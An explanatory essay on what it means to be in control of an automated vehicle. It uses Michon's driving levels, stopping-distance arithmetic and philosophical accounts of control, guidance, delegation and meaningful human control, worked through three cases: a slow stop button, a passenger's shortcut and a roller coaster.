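# What it means to be in control of an automated vehicle

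## Three cases and the questions they raise

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle in which a computer system does some or all of the driving. Some keep to their lane on a motorway while a driver watches, and others carry passengers through a city with nobody at the wheel. Being in control of such a vehicle roughly means having power over what it does. Engineers use the idea when they decide which pedals and buttons to fit, courts use it when they decide who is responsible for a crash, and psychologists use it when they measure how people steer alongside a machine or how far they feel in charge of it. The word "control" has different meanings across these uses. This seldom matters in an ordinary car, where the same person picks the destination, decides when to overtake and turns the wheel. Automation divides such tasks between people and machines, so "she was in control of the car" could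 refer to any of those tasks.

Suppose a passenger is sitting in the back of a self-driving car when a child steps off the kerb ahead. The passenger wants the car to brake, but she has no pedal. She has only a stop button on a screen, and when she presses it, the car doesn't stop until it has found a place to pull over.

On another day the same passenger knows a shortcut and wants the car to take it. Terken and Pfleging (2020) discuss a similar case in *Toward Shared Control Between Automated Vehicles and Users*. A taxi passenger can tell the driver about the shortcut. Terken and Pfleging assume that a passenger in a fully automated car without controls for steering or manoeuvring could not change the route once under way, and they conclude that designers should give her a way to do so.

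On a roller coaster, a bar holds the rider in his seat and the track fixes every turn. He cannot slow, stop or steer the train, and he has paid for that lack of control. However, researchers have also built a ride that moves with its rider's breathing.

In each case, one could argue that the person is in control or that they are not. The passenger who presses the stop button can stop the car, but not before it reaches the child. The passenger with the shortcut has no influence over the steering and wants none, but if the car accepts her route, she reaches her destination by the road she chose. The rider has no influence once the ride starts, but he chose the ride, could see the track from the queue, and experiences nothing he did not agree to.

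The answers no longer conflict once we specify what the person controls, by what means, within what time, and whether she is using that control or only has it available. These four questions are a reading aid, not an established theory. They combine distinctions that traffic psychologists, engineers and philosophers tend to draw separately, and someone else might reasonably use three questions or six.

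### Control over what: Michon's three levels

The usual answer to "control over what?" in driving comes from John Michon, a Dutch psychologist who divided the driving task into three levels in 1971 and elaborated the scheme in 1985. *Towards a Functional System Architecture for Automated Vehicles* (2017) traces the division to his inaugural lecture and also describes a similar one from 1982, in which Donges distinguished navigation, guidance and stabilisation.

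Schaap (2012), in *Driving Behaviour in Unexpected Situations*, describes the model in full. At the strategic level, the driver chooses the destination, arrival time, means of transport and route, along with general aims such as hurrying or enjoying the ride. The tactical level covers manoeuvres among other road users, such as overtaking, changing lanes, taking a turn and keeping a distance. The operational level covers steering, working the clutch and pressing the pedals. In normal driving, each level influences the one below it. At a city junction, the choice of route determines the lane, the speed and which other vehicles the driver has to deal with, and these determine the angle of the steering wheel and the pressure on the accelerator.

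Lower levels of control can also influence higher ones. On a slippery road the car may drift off its line, and the driver has to correct it at once, whatever the itinerary. Michon allowed for this in 1985, when he wrote that "goals may occasionally be adapted to fit the outcome of certain maneuvers". The model does not specify how the levels influence one another. Schaap notes that other researchers doubt whether the direction of influence switches at all, because they think drivers revise their goals continuously. Either way, a person who holds only strategic control can lose it because of what happens at the lower levels, as when the car cannot get across into the turning lane and she has to give up her shortcut.

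Two of the three cases are easy to classify by level. The passenger with the shortcut wants strategic control. The rider had a strategic choice before he boarded and has had no control since. Braking is harder to classify. *Learning Personalized Discretionary Lane-Change Initiation for Fully Autonomous Driving* (2020) lists stops among the tactical manoeuvres and pressing a pedal among the operational actions, so the passenger's "stop!" may be a request for either. If she feels sick and wants to get out, she is asking for a tactical manoeuvre. If a child is in the road, she is asking for the operational action of braking immediately, and a button that starts a search for a parking place would not do that.

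There is rough agreement about who should control the top and bottom levels of driving in an automated car. *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles* (2021) treats strategic tasks as the user's to determine and the other two levels as the part that engineers automate. Terken and Pfleging likewise leave destination and route to the user and steering to the car, though they say the car may refuse a requested arrival time that would mean speeding. They expect disputes at the tactical level. They imagine a car that stays behind two lorries until its motorway exit when a human driver would have passed them, and another that waits for minutes at a busy pedestrian crossing because it will not edge into a gap. In both situations, a user might want to influence what the car does without taking over the driving. Their cases come from watching traffic and talking to colleagues and experts,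 and they call the wishes they attribute to users speculative. Their analysis makes a demand for tactical control plausible, but it would take a survey or an experiment to find out how common that demand is.

A more basic complaint is that driving is more than a set of tasks. Stayton, Cefkin and Zhang (2017), in *Autonomous Individuals in Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that a parent who drives the children somewhere is also looking after them, and they doubt that a robotic chauffeur would leave that relationship unchanged. This seems right, and it limits the usefulness of Michon's levels, which separate the things a driver controls but do not explain why people care about having control.

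Engineers and regulators more often cite another scale, the levels of driving automation in SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016. It runs from Level 0 (no driving automation) to Level 5 (full driving automation). At Levels 1 and 2, the system assists and the driver must watch the road throughout. A Level 3 system drives by itself in certain conditions and asks the driver to take over when they end. A Level 4 system can bring the car to a safe stop if nobody responds, and a Level 5 system can handle every situation. The levels describe the roles the design assigns, not what people actually do, so a driver who ignores the road under Level 1 cruise control still has the role of driver. They also cover only what SAE calls the dynamic driving task, which, as *How to Drive* (2024) notes, includes operational and tactical functions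 but not strategic ones. A level number therefore does not specify who chooses the route, and J3016 itself treats the word "control" with caution.

### By what means, and in use or in reserve

A passenger might influence a car through a brake pedal, a button, a spoken request, a map on her phone or a call to a remote operator. A pedal acts on the brakes directly, while a spoken request goes to a system that may misunderstand, postpone or refuse it. In *Generic Intelligent Driver Support*, Michon and Kuiken (1992) ranked the ways an electronic co-driver could influence a human driver. Their scale starts with making things easier to see and rises through warning, advice, instruction, intervention (such as a device that limits speed) and cooperative driving to robot driving. Much the same scale can describe a passenger's influence on a machine, with advice the machine may ignore near the bottom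 and a brake pedal that nothing can override near the top.

A person can also hold any of these means without using it. Control is exercised when a person is pressing the brake, and standby when the person could press it but is reading instead. Stayton and colleagues created such a standby situation in a simulator at Nissan's research centre in Silicon Valley. Fourteen participants rode in a simulated automated car towards imaginary meetings, with work to do on their laptops or phones. The car halted at a construction zone and at an accident. Participants could take over manual control at any moment, or wait while a remote supervisor sent the car a new path. Until they took over, they had only standby control of the steering.

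Standby control is harder to verify than exercised control because there is no action to observe. The claim that a passenger who was reading could have stopped the car is about what would have happened if she had tried. That depends on the button, but also on whether she was awake, had noticed the danger and knew what the button did. The roller coaster rider is the easy case, because nothing would have happened if he had tried to stop the ride.

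### Within what time

*Learning Personalized Discretionary Lane-Change Initiation for Fully Autonomous Driving* assigns a time scale to each of Michon's levels: minutes to hours for strategic decisions, seconds for tactical ones, and hundreds of milliseconds for operational ones. Michon and Kuiken's co-driver was generally meant to inform and advise without interfering in the driving, but they allowed it something close to intervention in steering and braking because these often call for a very rapid response.

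Some arithmetic shows how much hangs on this. A car covers ground during the delay before the brakes come on, and more ground while they work. TU Delft's *Longitudinal driving*, a chapter of course material on traffic flow, includes both parts in its formula for a safe following distance. With speed v, delay t and deceleration a, the distance needed to stop is

v × t + v² / (2a)

At 50 km/h a car moves at 13.9 metres per second. If an alert driver with a foot near the pedal takes one second to start braking, and then brakes firmly at 7 m/s², the car travels about 14 metres before the brakes act and about 14 more while braking, 28 in all. The delay and braking rate are assumed round figures, and a tired driver or a wet road would make them worse. If a passenger instead has a stop button that takes five seconds to have any effect, the car travels about 69 metres before braking starts and, with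 the same braking, stops after about 83.

If the child is 30 metres ahead, the driver with the pedal stops two metres short. The car with the slow button reaches the child at full speed after 2.2 seconds, nearly three seconds before its brakes would have come on. The passenger had a means of stopping the car, and it worked as designed, but it gave her no control over this collision.

Turning the formula round gives the longest delay that still leaves a request any use. For an obstacle at distance D it is

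D / v − v / (2a)

which at 50 km/h comes to about 1.2 seconds for an obstacle 30 metres away and about 6.2 seconds for one at 100 metres. So the five-second button does give control over stopping for a fallen tree at 100 metres, and gives none for the child at 30. Whether a passenger "can stop the car" depends on how far off the thing is that she wants to stop for, and on the speed. At 100 km/h the same button uses up about 139 metres before braking begins.

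A delay that would make a request to brake for a child useless usually matters little for a change of route. At 50 km/h, a turning 400 metres ahead is 29 seconds away, so if her request takes five seconds to register, the car still has 24 seconds to change lanes and slow down. If the turning is too close and the car misses it, she can take the next one and lose a few minutes.

The car's sensors may already have detected the child and triggered the brakes. That protects the child but gives the passenger no more control, and she might be perfectly content with that. This is one reason to treat whether she is safe and whether she is in control as separate questions.

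### How loosely researchers use the neighbouring words

People often blur several of these distinctions when they talk about automated cars. Stayton and colleagues observe that by "autonomous car" people may mean a car that drives itself or one that makes its owner more autonomous, and that a car can do the first without the second, since a person who no longer has to drive may depend more heavily on systems she cannot influence.

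Specialists are not much more careful, at least in human-computer interaction, the field that studies how people use computing technology. Bennett, Metatla and colleagues (2023), in *How does HCI Understand Human Agency and Autonomy?*, reviewed how its researchers had used the words "agency" and "autonomy". In May 2022 they searched the abstracts and keywords of the field's main conference and five journals for these words and found 207 papers. They dropped 46 that did not discuss human agency or autonomy, including one about calibrating automatic brakes in cars, which left 161 papers from 1990 to 2022. They read 77 papers closely to build a coding scheme of seven categories, which the first author then applied to all 161.

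Only 58 papers defined either term explicitly. Another 47 implied a meaning by how they used the word, and in 55 the meaning was unclear or inconsistent. (These counts add up to 160, one short of the total.) Some of the explicit definitions did not help much. One explained autonomy as the ability to be one's own person, and another defined it as a sense of freedom and autonomy.

The reviewers found that researchers used the same words to study different things. Agency or autonomy concerned carrying out an action in 122 papers and making a choice in 99, and a paper could count under both. What people were materially able to bring about was covered in 113 papers and what they felt in 79, but only 33 discussed the two together. The papers also differed in time scale. Most covered episodes of up to a few hours (113) or periods of days or longer (77). Only 13 covered interactions lasting a few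 seconds or less, which would include the passenger's trouble with the brake. Those 13 studied the experience of causing an event but not choice, so their results do not apply to a dispute about the route.

One example closely resembles the situation in an automated car. In a cooperative video game, one player gave directions and the other carried them out. The paper on the game reported that agency had passed to the player who decided, but also that it had increased for the player who acted, because that player could visibly affect the game world. Both statements may well be true, since the first is about control over the decision and the second is about control over the execution. Using the word "agency" for both obscures this difference.

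The review is indirect evidence about "control" in vehicles. It did not search for the word "control", and it covered a field in which cars are a side topic. One person did nearly all the coding, and a second coder checked a sample of 13 papers. Traffic research is in some ways better off because it can use Michon's levels. Still, a claim about a passenger's control also needs to distinguish acting from deciding, being able from feeling able, and control over seconds from control over days, which the 161 papers blurred.

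Bennett and colleagues call agency and autonomy "umbrella constructs" but do not want to abolish them. They point out that emotion and socio-economic status are also umbrella concepts, and that both are still useful in science. They ask authors to state which aspect they are studying and how it relates to the others. This also has a practical benefit for claims about one person in one car, because different aspects require different evidence. A vehicle's log can show when a brake command arrived and when the wheels began to slow, but researchers have to ask the passenger whether she felt in charge.

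## Philosophical accounts of control

Two people who disagree about whether the passenger with the stop button is in control may be talking past each other. "Control" could be ambiguous, with several separate meanings, like "bank", and each speaker may have picked a different one. It could also be underspecified, with a single meaning (roughly, power over what something does) that leaves details open. "Parent", for example, has a single meaning that covers both mothers and fathers.

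If "control" is ambiguous, the two need to agree on a meaning or use a different word for each meaning to settle their dispute. If it is underspecified, they need to fill in details, such as what the passenger controls and how fast. If they fill in the same details and still disagree, they disagree about what control is, a question philosophers have answered in several ways.

### One meaning or several

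Linguists test whether a word is ambiguous by using it once to cover two different cases. Arnold Zwicky and Jerrold Sadock's *Ambiguity Tests and How to Fail Them* (1975) reviews the standard tests. "Anna caught a bus and Ben a cold" sounds like a joke because a single "caught" has to cover both boarding a vehicle and falling ill, an effect called zeugma. "She controls the route and the car the brakes" does not sound like a joke, although choosing a road and squeezing a brake disc have little in common. This suggests that "control" has a single meaning that covers both.

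A related test uses "so did" or "so does". "Anna went to the bank, and so did Ben" cannot mean that Anna went to the river and Ben went to withdraw cash, but "The driver controls the train, and so does the signaller" can be true when the driver works the throttle and the signaller works only the signals. Another test is whether a speaker can affirm and deny the same word of one thing without contradiction. Someone standing by a river can truthfully say "this is a bank and it isn't a bank", though it sounds odd. "She controls the car and she doesn't control it" needs an explanation, perhaps that she decides where it goes but not how fast.

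"Control" seems to have a single meaning that leaves open what the person controls and by what means. It is harder to tell whether exercised and standby control are separate meanings. "She controls the brakes, but she isn't controlling them right now" makes sense, which might suggest that they are. But "he smokes, but he isn't smoking right now" also makes sense, and "smoke" means the same in both halves. The English simple present can describe a standing habit or power, while the "-ing" form describes something under way, so the grammar may explain the difference without a second meaning. The phrase "in control" doesn't mark this difference. It can describe both a woman pressing the brake and a woman reading with the brake at her feet, so people can easily disagree about what it means.

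None of these tests is decisive. "Lunch was delicious but took forever" does not sound like a joke either, although "lunch" refers to both the food and the event. Many linguists place such words between ambiguity and underspecification and call this polysemy, a family of related senses. Dirk Geeraerts argued in 1993 that the tests can contradict one another and that a change of context can reverse a result. The tests also depend on how a sentence sounds, and speakers may differ over the sentence about the route and the brakes. Underspecification still seems the more likely account of "control". If it is right, a good definition should fit all three cases once someone has supplied the details.

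Suppose that the speed, the distance to the child and the five-second stop button are the same as before, so the button works too late. Suppose also that the car in the shortcut case accepts any lawful route, and that the roller coaster is an ordinary one.

### Getting the outcome one wants

Daniel Dennett defined control in *Elbow Room* (1984), his book on free will. On his definition, A controls B if A can drive B into any of B's normal states that A wants B to be in. Someone flying a model aeroplane by radio controls it if she can make it climb, turn or land when she wants to. She doesn't need to be able to make it swim, because swimming is not one of its normal states. A gust that flips the plane over does not control it, because a gust has no wants. In a lecture at Amherst College, Dennett (2019) used remote control and ballistic trajectories to show that causing something is different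 from controlling it. Someone who throws a ball, for example, causes its flight but cannot change it after letting go.

The definition does not mention time, but whether the passenger has control in the case of the child depends on it. She can get the car to stop, but not before it reaches the child. The definition can account for this if the description of the state she wants includes the deadline. The passenger with the shortcut can put the car on any lawful road, so she controls the route. She does not control the whole car, because its normal states include lanes and speeds she cannot choose. The roller coaster rider cannot put the train into any state she wants.

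Requiring that an agent can produce "any" normal state seems too strict, because few drivers can do this with a car on an icy road, and it would be strange to say that they have no control. Kearns, in a poster at Florida State University, allows for degrees. An agent controls a state of affairs to the degree that her attitudes in favour of it, such as wanting or intending it, bring it about in the normal way and make it probable. Kearns also separates effectiveness (how reliably the agent gets the result) from fineness and extent. A tightrope walker's control over his own body is high in all three. The passenger with the shortcut has highly effective control, since the car nearly always takes the road she names. Her control is low in fineness, because she cannot choose where in the lane the car drives, and low in extent, because she affects only the route.

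Dennett's discussion also bears on machines that steer themselves. As Wheeler explains in *Autonomy*, a person can control something that controls itself by arranging the circumstances to which it predictably reacts. If an automated car reliably brakes for pedestrians, someone who steps into the road at a safe distance because she wants it to stop seems to meet Dennett's definition of control, at least over stopping. A child who wanders off the kerb triggers the same braking but controls nothing, because she has no wish about the car. So a stranger on the pavement, with no button to press, may have more control over whether the car stops now than the passenger inside it.

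### Power held in reserve

Dennett's "can" covers people who have a power but are not using it. Harry Frankfurt had already examined that situation in "The Problem of Action" (1978), where he asked what separates the things people do from the things that merely happen to them. The usual answer, the causal theory, was that a movement is an action if the person's own beliefs and desires cause it. This theory has trouble with cases where they cause it in an odd way. Suppose a passenger wants the car to stop, and wanting it makes her so nervous that she drops her bag on the stop button. Her desire caused the stop, but stopping the car was not something she did. Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, argues that philosophers should stop trying to rescue the causal theory from such cases and start from the intuition that control is what identifies agency.

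Frankfurt's alternative is guidance. A movement is purposive if something would correct it when other forces pushed it off course, and it is an action when the person guides it. Carter retells two of his examples. A person's pupils widen when the light fades, which is a purposive movement that the person does not guide. A driver coasts downhill by gravity alone, satisfied with the speed and direction, and may never adjust either. Frankfurt still counts the car's movement as under the driver's guidance, because the driver is ready to step in and is in a position to do so more or less effectively.

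The roller coaster rider is in nearly the same situation as Al. Gravity pulls him downhill too, he is happy with his speed and direction, and he does nothing to change them. But unlike Al, he could not change them if he became unhappy with them. So Al guides his car but the rider does not guide the train, even though their behavior might look the same on film.

The passenger who sees the child fails Frankfurt's test for another reason. She is fully ready to act but is not in a position to act in time. The passenger with the shortcut passes the test, and still passes while silent if she is following the route and would redirect the car if it went wrong. A ride that moves with its rider's breathing is a borderline case, because breathing happens by itself, like the widening of the pupil, but the rider can take it over by holding his breath.

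Frankfurt's and Kearns's accounts also differ on Al's case. Al's wishes do not appear to cause the car's speed, since gravity would produce the same speed if he had no wishes. On Kearns's definition, he therefore seems to have no control over the speed until he brakes. A defender of causal theories can reply that Al keeps his foot off the brake because he likes the speed, so his liking it is a cause. This reply works while Al is thinking about his speed but is less convincing when he is humming along to the radio. Frankfurt's followers adopted his account partly to deal with such automatic and habitual actions. However, *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021) finds the existing versions of that account problematic and argues for starting instead from Elizabeth Anscombe's view, on which actions differ in kind from mere bodily movements.

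The political philosopher Philip Pettit calls a similar idea virtual control. His example is a cowboy who rides alongside a herd, lets the cattle go their own way while they head in the right direction, and intervenes only if they stray. In *Rational choice, functional selection and empty black boxes*, Pettit (2000) uses a simpler example to explain what such an unused power does. A ball rolls in a straight line between two rows of posts and never touches them. The posts do not explain why the ball started rolling straight or why it is still doing so, but they do explain why it would stay on course if something knocked it, which Pettit calls resilience. This idea helps in assessing a claim about standby control, because it raises the question of which disturbances the controller could correct.

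Pettit (2024), a handout about how citizens control a government, distinguishes hands-on from arms-length control, as well as active from standby control. A driver braking with her foot has hands-on control. A passenger typing in a new destination has active control at arm's length, which becomes standby control when she sits back and checks the map occasionally. A passenger who sees a child in the road also has arms-length control over stopping, but it takes effect too late to prevent a collision.

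Frankfurt's requirement of readiness limits who can control a car without actively intervening. Without it, too many people would count, including a passenger, a remote supervisor and a police officer with a roadblock, since each could stop the car. The requirement excludes most of them. The officer, for example, has no interest in this car and is not watching it. The cowboy, likewise, has to keep an eye on the herd. More than one person may still qualify. In the Nissan simulator that Stayton and colleagues used, both the participant and the remote supervisor could step in when the car halted, and it seems harmless to say that both had standby control.

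### When no other outcome was possible

In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza describe a learner in a car with dual controls. She decides to turn right and steers the car right. Unknown to her, if she had shown any sign of going another way, the instructor would have steered the car to the right himself.

Fischer and Ravizza say that the learner has guidance control, because the turn came from her own process of responding to reasons and the instructor did nothing. She lacks regulative control, because she could not have made the car go anywhere else. They hold that guidance control is all the control a person needs to be morally responsible. Meaningful human control, an idea from the ethics of automated systems, builds on guidance control.

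Fischer and Ravizza count the car as responding to her, even though it would have gone right in any case, because they set aside interventions that never happened. If she had steered left and the instructor had done nothing, the car would have gone left, so the turn depended on her in the way guidance control requires.

A passenger asks an automated car to take a shortcut, and it does so because she asked. Roadworks have closed the main road, however, so the car would have taken the shortcut whatever she asked for. She has guidance control over the route but no regulative control. If the car instead never registers her request and takes the shortcut because of its traffic data, she has neither kind of control. The two journeys look the same from the back seat, and she will probably believe that she chose the road in both.

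She has neither kind of control over the collision with the child. The car hits the child whether or not she presses the button. She does have both kinds of control over whether the car stops later.

Frankfurt invented this type of example himself. In 1969 he used one to argue that people can be responsible for an act even when they could not have done otherwise. Di Nucci argues that this example conflicts with the account of guidance Frankfurt gave in 1978. If guiding the car requires being in a position to correct its course, the learner is not in that position, because the instructor would cancel any attempt to turn left. She then does not seem to be guiding the turn by the 1978 account, although the 1969 argument depends on her acting.

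The learner seems to have guidance over how the car turns, since the instructor will let her slow down, take the corner wider or steer round a pothole. But the example is about whether the car turns right, and these corrections don't show that she has guidance over that.

The instructor resembles Pettit's cowboy because he lets the learner drive but would step in if she went the wrong way. She exercises control over the turn while he has standby control over it, and the two are compatible. A car that overrides its driver in an emergency could be in the instructor's position, with the driver in the learner's.

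### Control through a delegate

Di Nucci's book *The Control Paradox* (2020) starts from a puzzle about technology in general. People often use a machine to gain more control over a task, then worry that the machine has taken control away from them. He argues that delegating a task can preserve or even increase control over what matters to the person who delegates it. For example, someone who cannot react in under a second might buy a car that can. She gives up control of the pedal but gets something she wanted the pedal for, such as stopping in time.

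The blogger tsvibt (2022) calls the mechanism "control transmission", in which X controls Z by controlling how Y controls Z. For example, a taxi passenger who tells the driver about a shortcut controls the route through the driver's steering.

Suppose a passenger picked her car because it brakes for pedestrians, and it brakes for a child before she has looked up. Frankfurt and Dennett would say that she did not control the braking. Following Di Nucci's account of delegation, one could say that she controlled whether the child came to harm, because she had delegated the task of protecting pedestrians to the car.

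### The verdicts compared

The philosophers did not write about these three cases, so the table applies their ideas to them.

| Account | Braking for the child | Taking the shortcut | Riding the roller coaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett: can get any normal state she wants | No. She can get "stopped" but not "stopped in time" | Yes over the route, no over lanes and speed | No |
| Frankfurt: ready and able to correct | No. Ready but not able | Yes, even while she is silent | No. Content but not able |
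| Fischer and Ravizza, guidance control | No over the collision, yes over the later stop | Yes, if the car turns off because she asked | No over the train, yes over boarding |
| Fischer and Ravizza, regulative control | No over the collision, yes over the later stop | Only if the car would have taken another road at her request | No over the train, yes over boarding |
| Pettit: would intervene if it strayed | No. Her intervention comes too late | Yes, active when she asks and standby when she does not | No, unless setting something up counts |
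| Di Nucci: delegated the task to serve her end | Yes, if she chose a car that brakes on her behalf | Yes | Doubtful. He chose the ride, but nothing on it acts for him |

People mostly agree about the shortcut and the roller coaster, which fits the idea that "control" has one meaning. Dennett's and Di Nucci's answers about the child do not conflict once the details are specified. Dennett's "no" is about her stopping the car herself within two seconds, while Di Nucci's "yes" is about her keeping the child safe by means of a machine, through a choice she made months earlier.

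People who agree on exactly what the learner did, what the instructor would have done and where the car went can still dispute whether the learner controlled the direction of the turn. Fischer and Ravizza settle this by giving each side its own term. This is sensible, but they thereby concede that the unqualified word "control" leaves unclear whether control requires an available alternative. A similar dispute remains over whether Al controls his speed. One side requires that his wishes cause the speed, and the other requires only that he could change it.

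### Inattention

Suppose Al falls asleep halfway down the hill. The pedals are still there, and he still knows how to use them. Philosophers would say that he keeps the general ability to brake, just as a sleeping swimmer can still swim, but has lost the specific ability to do it now. He clearly fails Frankfurt's test, because he is not ready to step in. The answer is less obvious for most inattentive people, who are awake but reading or looking out of the window.

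Pettit's account has a place for them, because his standby controllers do not watch all the time either. In the paper on rational choice, he argues that people mostly follow habit and custom without thinking of their own interests. But "alarm bells" ring when a habit is about to seriously harm those interests, and people then start to calculate. In Pettit's terms, the person runs under "cultural pilot" and returns "to manual" when the terrain gets dangerous. The alarm bells are signals in the situation, which may be unusual or of a kind that has gone badly for the person before, or in which her own behaviour may have begun to drift.

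On this model, a passenger who is reading keeps standby control if something reliably gets her attention soon enough. A rumble strip at the edge of the road, which is close to being one of Pettit's posts, does this for a drowsy driver.

Intervening soon enough can require the passenger's close attention. At 50 km/h, with a tree 100 metres away, the slow button uses up five of the 6.2 seconds available. The passenger therefore has about 1.2 seconds to notice the tree and press the button, and if she takes longer, she loses the control she nominally had. If she is reading and takes three seconds to look up and press, the total delay is eight seconds, and the tree has to be at least 125 metres away for her to intervene in time. She can be just as absorbed in her book and still have standby control over the route, because a wrong turn delays her by only a few minutes.

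Pettit's example of the ball suggests the same answer. No set of posts withstands every knock, so any claim about standby control has to be limited to certain knocks. An inattentive person keeps standby control over slow, noticeable departures but loses it over sudden ones, so it seems wrong to say without qualification that she has kept or lost it.

Two difficulties remain. Pettit says that whether the alarm bells change people's behaviour is an empirical matter, and for self-interest he relies on some two thousand years of received opinion that few people resist temptation. There is no comparable body of opinion about people who supervise automated cars, so this part needs experiments. The other difficulty is that in an automated car the alarm is often part of the machine it is meant to guard against. If the sensors miss a child, the car neither brakes nor warns the driver. A warning that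 depends on the car's computer may fail when the computer does, whereas a rumble strip still works.

Hindriks (2021), in *Rules, Equilibria and Virtual Control*, raises the opposite worry, that a supposedly idle cause may have been influencing behaviour all along. In one of Pettit's examples, a golf club member starts to weigh costs and benefits only when the fees go up. Hindriks points out that golfers commonly compare fees before they join, so self-interest was probably involved from the start. He also objects that Pettit's theory lets only one factor explain a given behaviour, when rules and self-interest often work together.

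Both objections also apply to cars. A passenger who says nothing for a whole journey is still exercising control indirectly if the car chose the road because it had stored her requests from earlier trips. Her preferences were then an active cause of the choice, although she may look like a standby controller. A driver who rests her hands on the wheel while the car steers may be making small corrections, in which case it would be a mistake to ask which of the two was in control.

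### Delegation and trust

A sceptic about delegation will say that a passenger whose car brakes for a child does not control anything. She trusts the car, and her trust is well placed. A bus passenger also gets what she wants when the driver brakes for a child, but hardly anyone would say that she controls the braking.

One way to tell control from trust is to vary what the person wants and see whether the delegate's behaviour changes. If the taxi passenger had asked for the main road, the driver would have taken it, so she controls the route through him. If the passenger in the automated car had been in a hurry and had not cared about pedestrians, the car would still have braked for the child, so its braking does not depend on her wishes, even though it matches them. By this test, she trusts the car with the braking and controls the route.

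Di Nucci's defender can answer that the test is applied at the wrong moment. The passenger's wishes made a difference when she chose the car. Had she cared about something else, she would have chosen another car, and the child might have been less safe. Pettit has a political argument that would support this answer. *democracy setup and control* (2007), a blog post arising from a philosophy seminar, reports his distinction between deputies, who respond to the people's will, and proxies, who only indicate it. A politician hoping for re-election is a deputy. Members of a citizens' assembly drawn by lot are proxies, because they face no election and have no incentive to follow anyone's wishes but their own. Pettit still counts such an assembly as a form of popular control because of how the people set it up. A car that accepts a new route resembles a deputy, while one that brakes for children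 whatever the passenger wants resembles a proxy.

This helps, but less than it first seems to, because the manufacturer set up the braking system and the passenger only bought it. Pettit's citizens can also amend their constitution, and in the 2024 handout he says that this gives them "some derived control" over the measures it imposes. A passenger who dislikes the way her car brakes may only be able to buy a different one next year. That is derived control too, but it is weak and slow. She would have more control if she could change the settings, or switch the car off in time to make a difference.

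Kearns's degrees of control help clarify Di Nucci's stronger claim that delegation can increase control. Suppose, with invented figures, that a woman who drives herself would stop in time for 90 out of 100 children, and that the automated car she could buy would stop for 99. If she buys it for that reason, her wish to spare children becomes more effective, but her control becomes less fine because she can no longer choose how hard to brake or whether to swerve. Her control has increased in one respect and decreased in another, which is not a paradox. If her employer had supplied the car and she had never thought about its brakes, the children would be just as safe, but she would not have gained control because her wishes played no part in making them safer.

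### Choosing the ride

If setting up a process can count as controlling it, perhaps the roller coaster rider controls the ride by having chosen it.

It can be rational to give up control in order to get something one wants, as the rider of an automated vehicle does. In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his sailors tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. He gives up control over his own body but keeps control over where the ship goes, because the crew is following his earlier order. Wheeler describes a milder case, of the kind Dennett discusses, in which a tennis player tosses a coin or spins a racquet to decide who serves first. The player deliberately leaves the decision to chance, which Wheeler suggests calling "meta-autonomy".

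But the player who spins the racquet does not control how it lands, which is the reason for spinning it. Someone who chooses to give up control controls that choice, but not what happens afterwards. Dennett's discussion of ballistic trajectories supports this. The rider has an even weaker claim to control than someone who throws a ball, because the thrower at least sets the ball's speed and direction, while the train would follow the same track if the rider had stayed at home.

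Pettit's argument applies much better to the ride's designer than to the rider, since she shaped the track to produce these drops and could have shaped it differently. It also applies better to Odysseus, because the sailors' course depended on his orders. The rider chose whether to be on the train. If the park has eight rides, he could choose among eight experiences, each fixed in advance. In Kearns's terms, this is effective but very coarse control over how he spent his afternoon.

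A passenger in a car that accepts no requests after departure is in much the same position. She controlled which journey to begin, but whether she controls anything after the doors close depends on what the car would do if she changed her mind.

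## Why control matters morally: responsibility and personal autonomy

A passenger who controls nothing during a ride has not necessarily lost anything she had a right to. People who board a train give up control over its speed and track, and hardly anyone thinks the railway has wronged them. Whether a car should give a person some control depends on what purpose that control would serve.

Philosophers who write about automated cars mostly give two reasons why control matters morally. One is responsibility. If a car injures a child, there should be someone who could have prevented it and whom the parents can fairly hold accountable. The other is personal autonomy, a person's ability to live according to her own aims. Responsibility mainly protects the people a car might hurt, and control by an engineer or remote supervisor may serve that purpose as well as control by the person in the seat.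 Autonomy concerns the passenger's life, so it matters whether she makes a decision or the manufacturer makes it for her. The two reasons can therefore support giving different controls to different people.

### Answering for what a car does

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Campaigners used it to demand that people, not computers, remain in control of decisions to use lethal force. Many governments and scholars liked the demand, but nobody had a detailed account of what would satisfy it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to supply one that engineers could design for and that would also cover cars. They wanted to prevent what philosophers call a responsibility gap, in which a machine does harm but nobody had enough control over it to deserve the blame.

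Putting a person "in the loop" does not close the responsibility gap. She may press a button by reflex whenever a light comes on, or have real influence over the machine but misunderstand what it can do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from guidance control, Fischer and Ravizza's idea that a responsible act comes from the person's own reasons-responsive process, and extend that process to include machines. If people act through a car, the car has to respond to reasons too (tracking), and somebody has to be responsible for what it does (tracing). A system has to meet both conditions.

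Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The term comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which holds that a person knows something only if her belief would have been different had the facts been different. A car tracks the presence of children in the road if it would register a child whenever one was there, and only then. It must also act on that information as people have reason to, by braking.

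A good record is not enough to show tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies without a mistake but turned out to be detecting snow, which happened to be in the background of most of the wolf photographs. Similarly, a car that had learned to slow down near school buses could avoid hitting any child on its usual streets but fail to brake for a child on a street without a bus. Since no sensor is perfect, someone also has to decide how much reliability is enough for a given purpose.

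Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold her to account for what the system does. The usual example is a drunk driver. She cannot drive properly at the moment of the crash, but her responsibility traces back to when she chose to drink, knowing that she would drive. If someone had slipped a drug into her tea, responsibility would trace back to that person instead.

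With automated systems, responsibility often traces back to several people. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss an airline pilot whose collision avoidance system can steer the plane by itself. The pilot ought to check beforehand whether the cockpit will let him do what he may have to do. If he skips this check and later finds himself locked in, he may be responsible for the accident. But he cannot inspect everything, so if he did his part and an engineer or mechanic did not, the responsibility shifts to them. Designers also have a duty to give him a system he can check.

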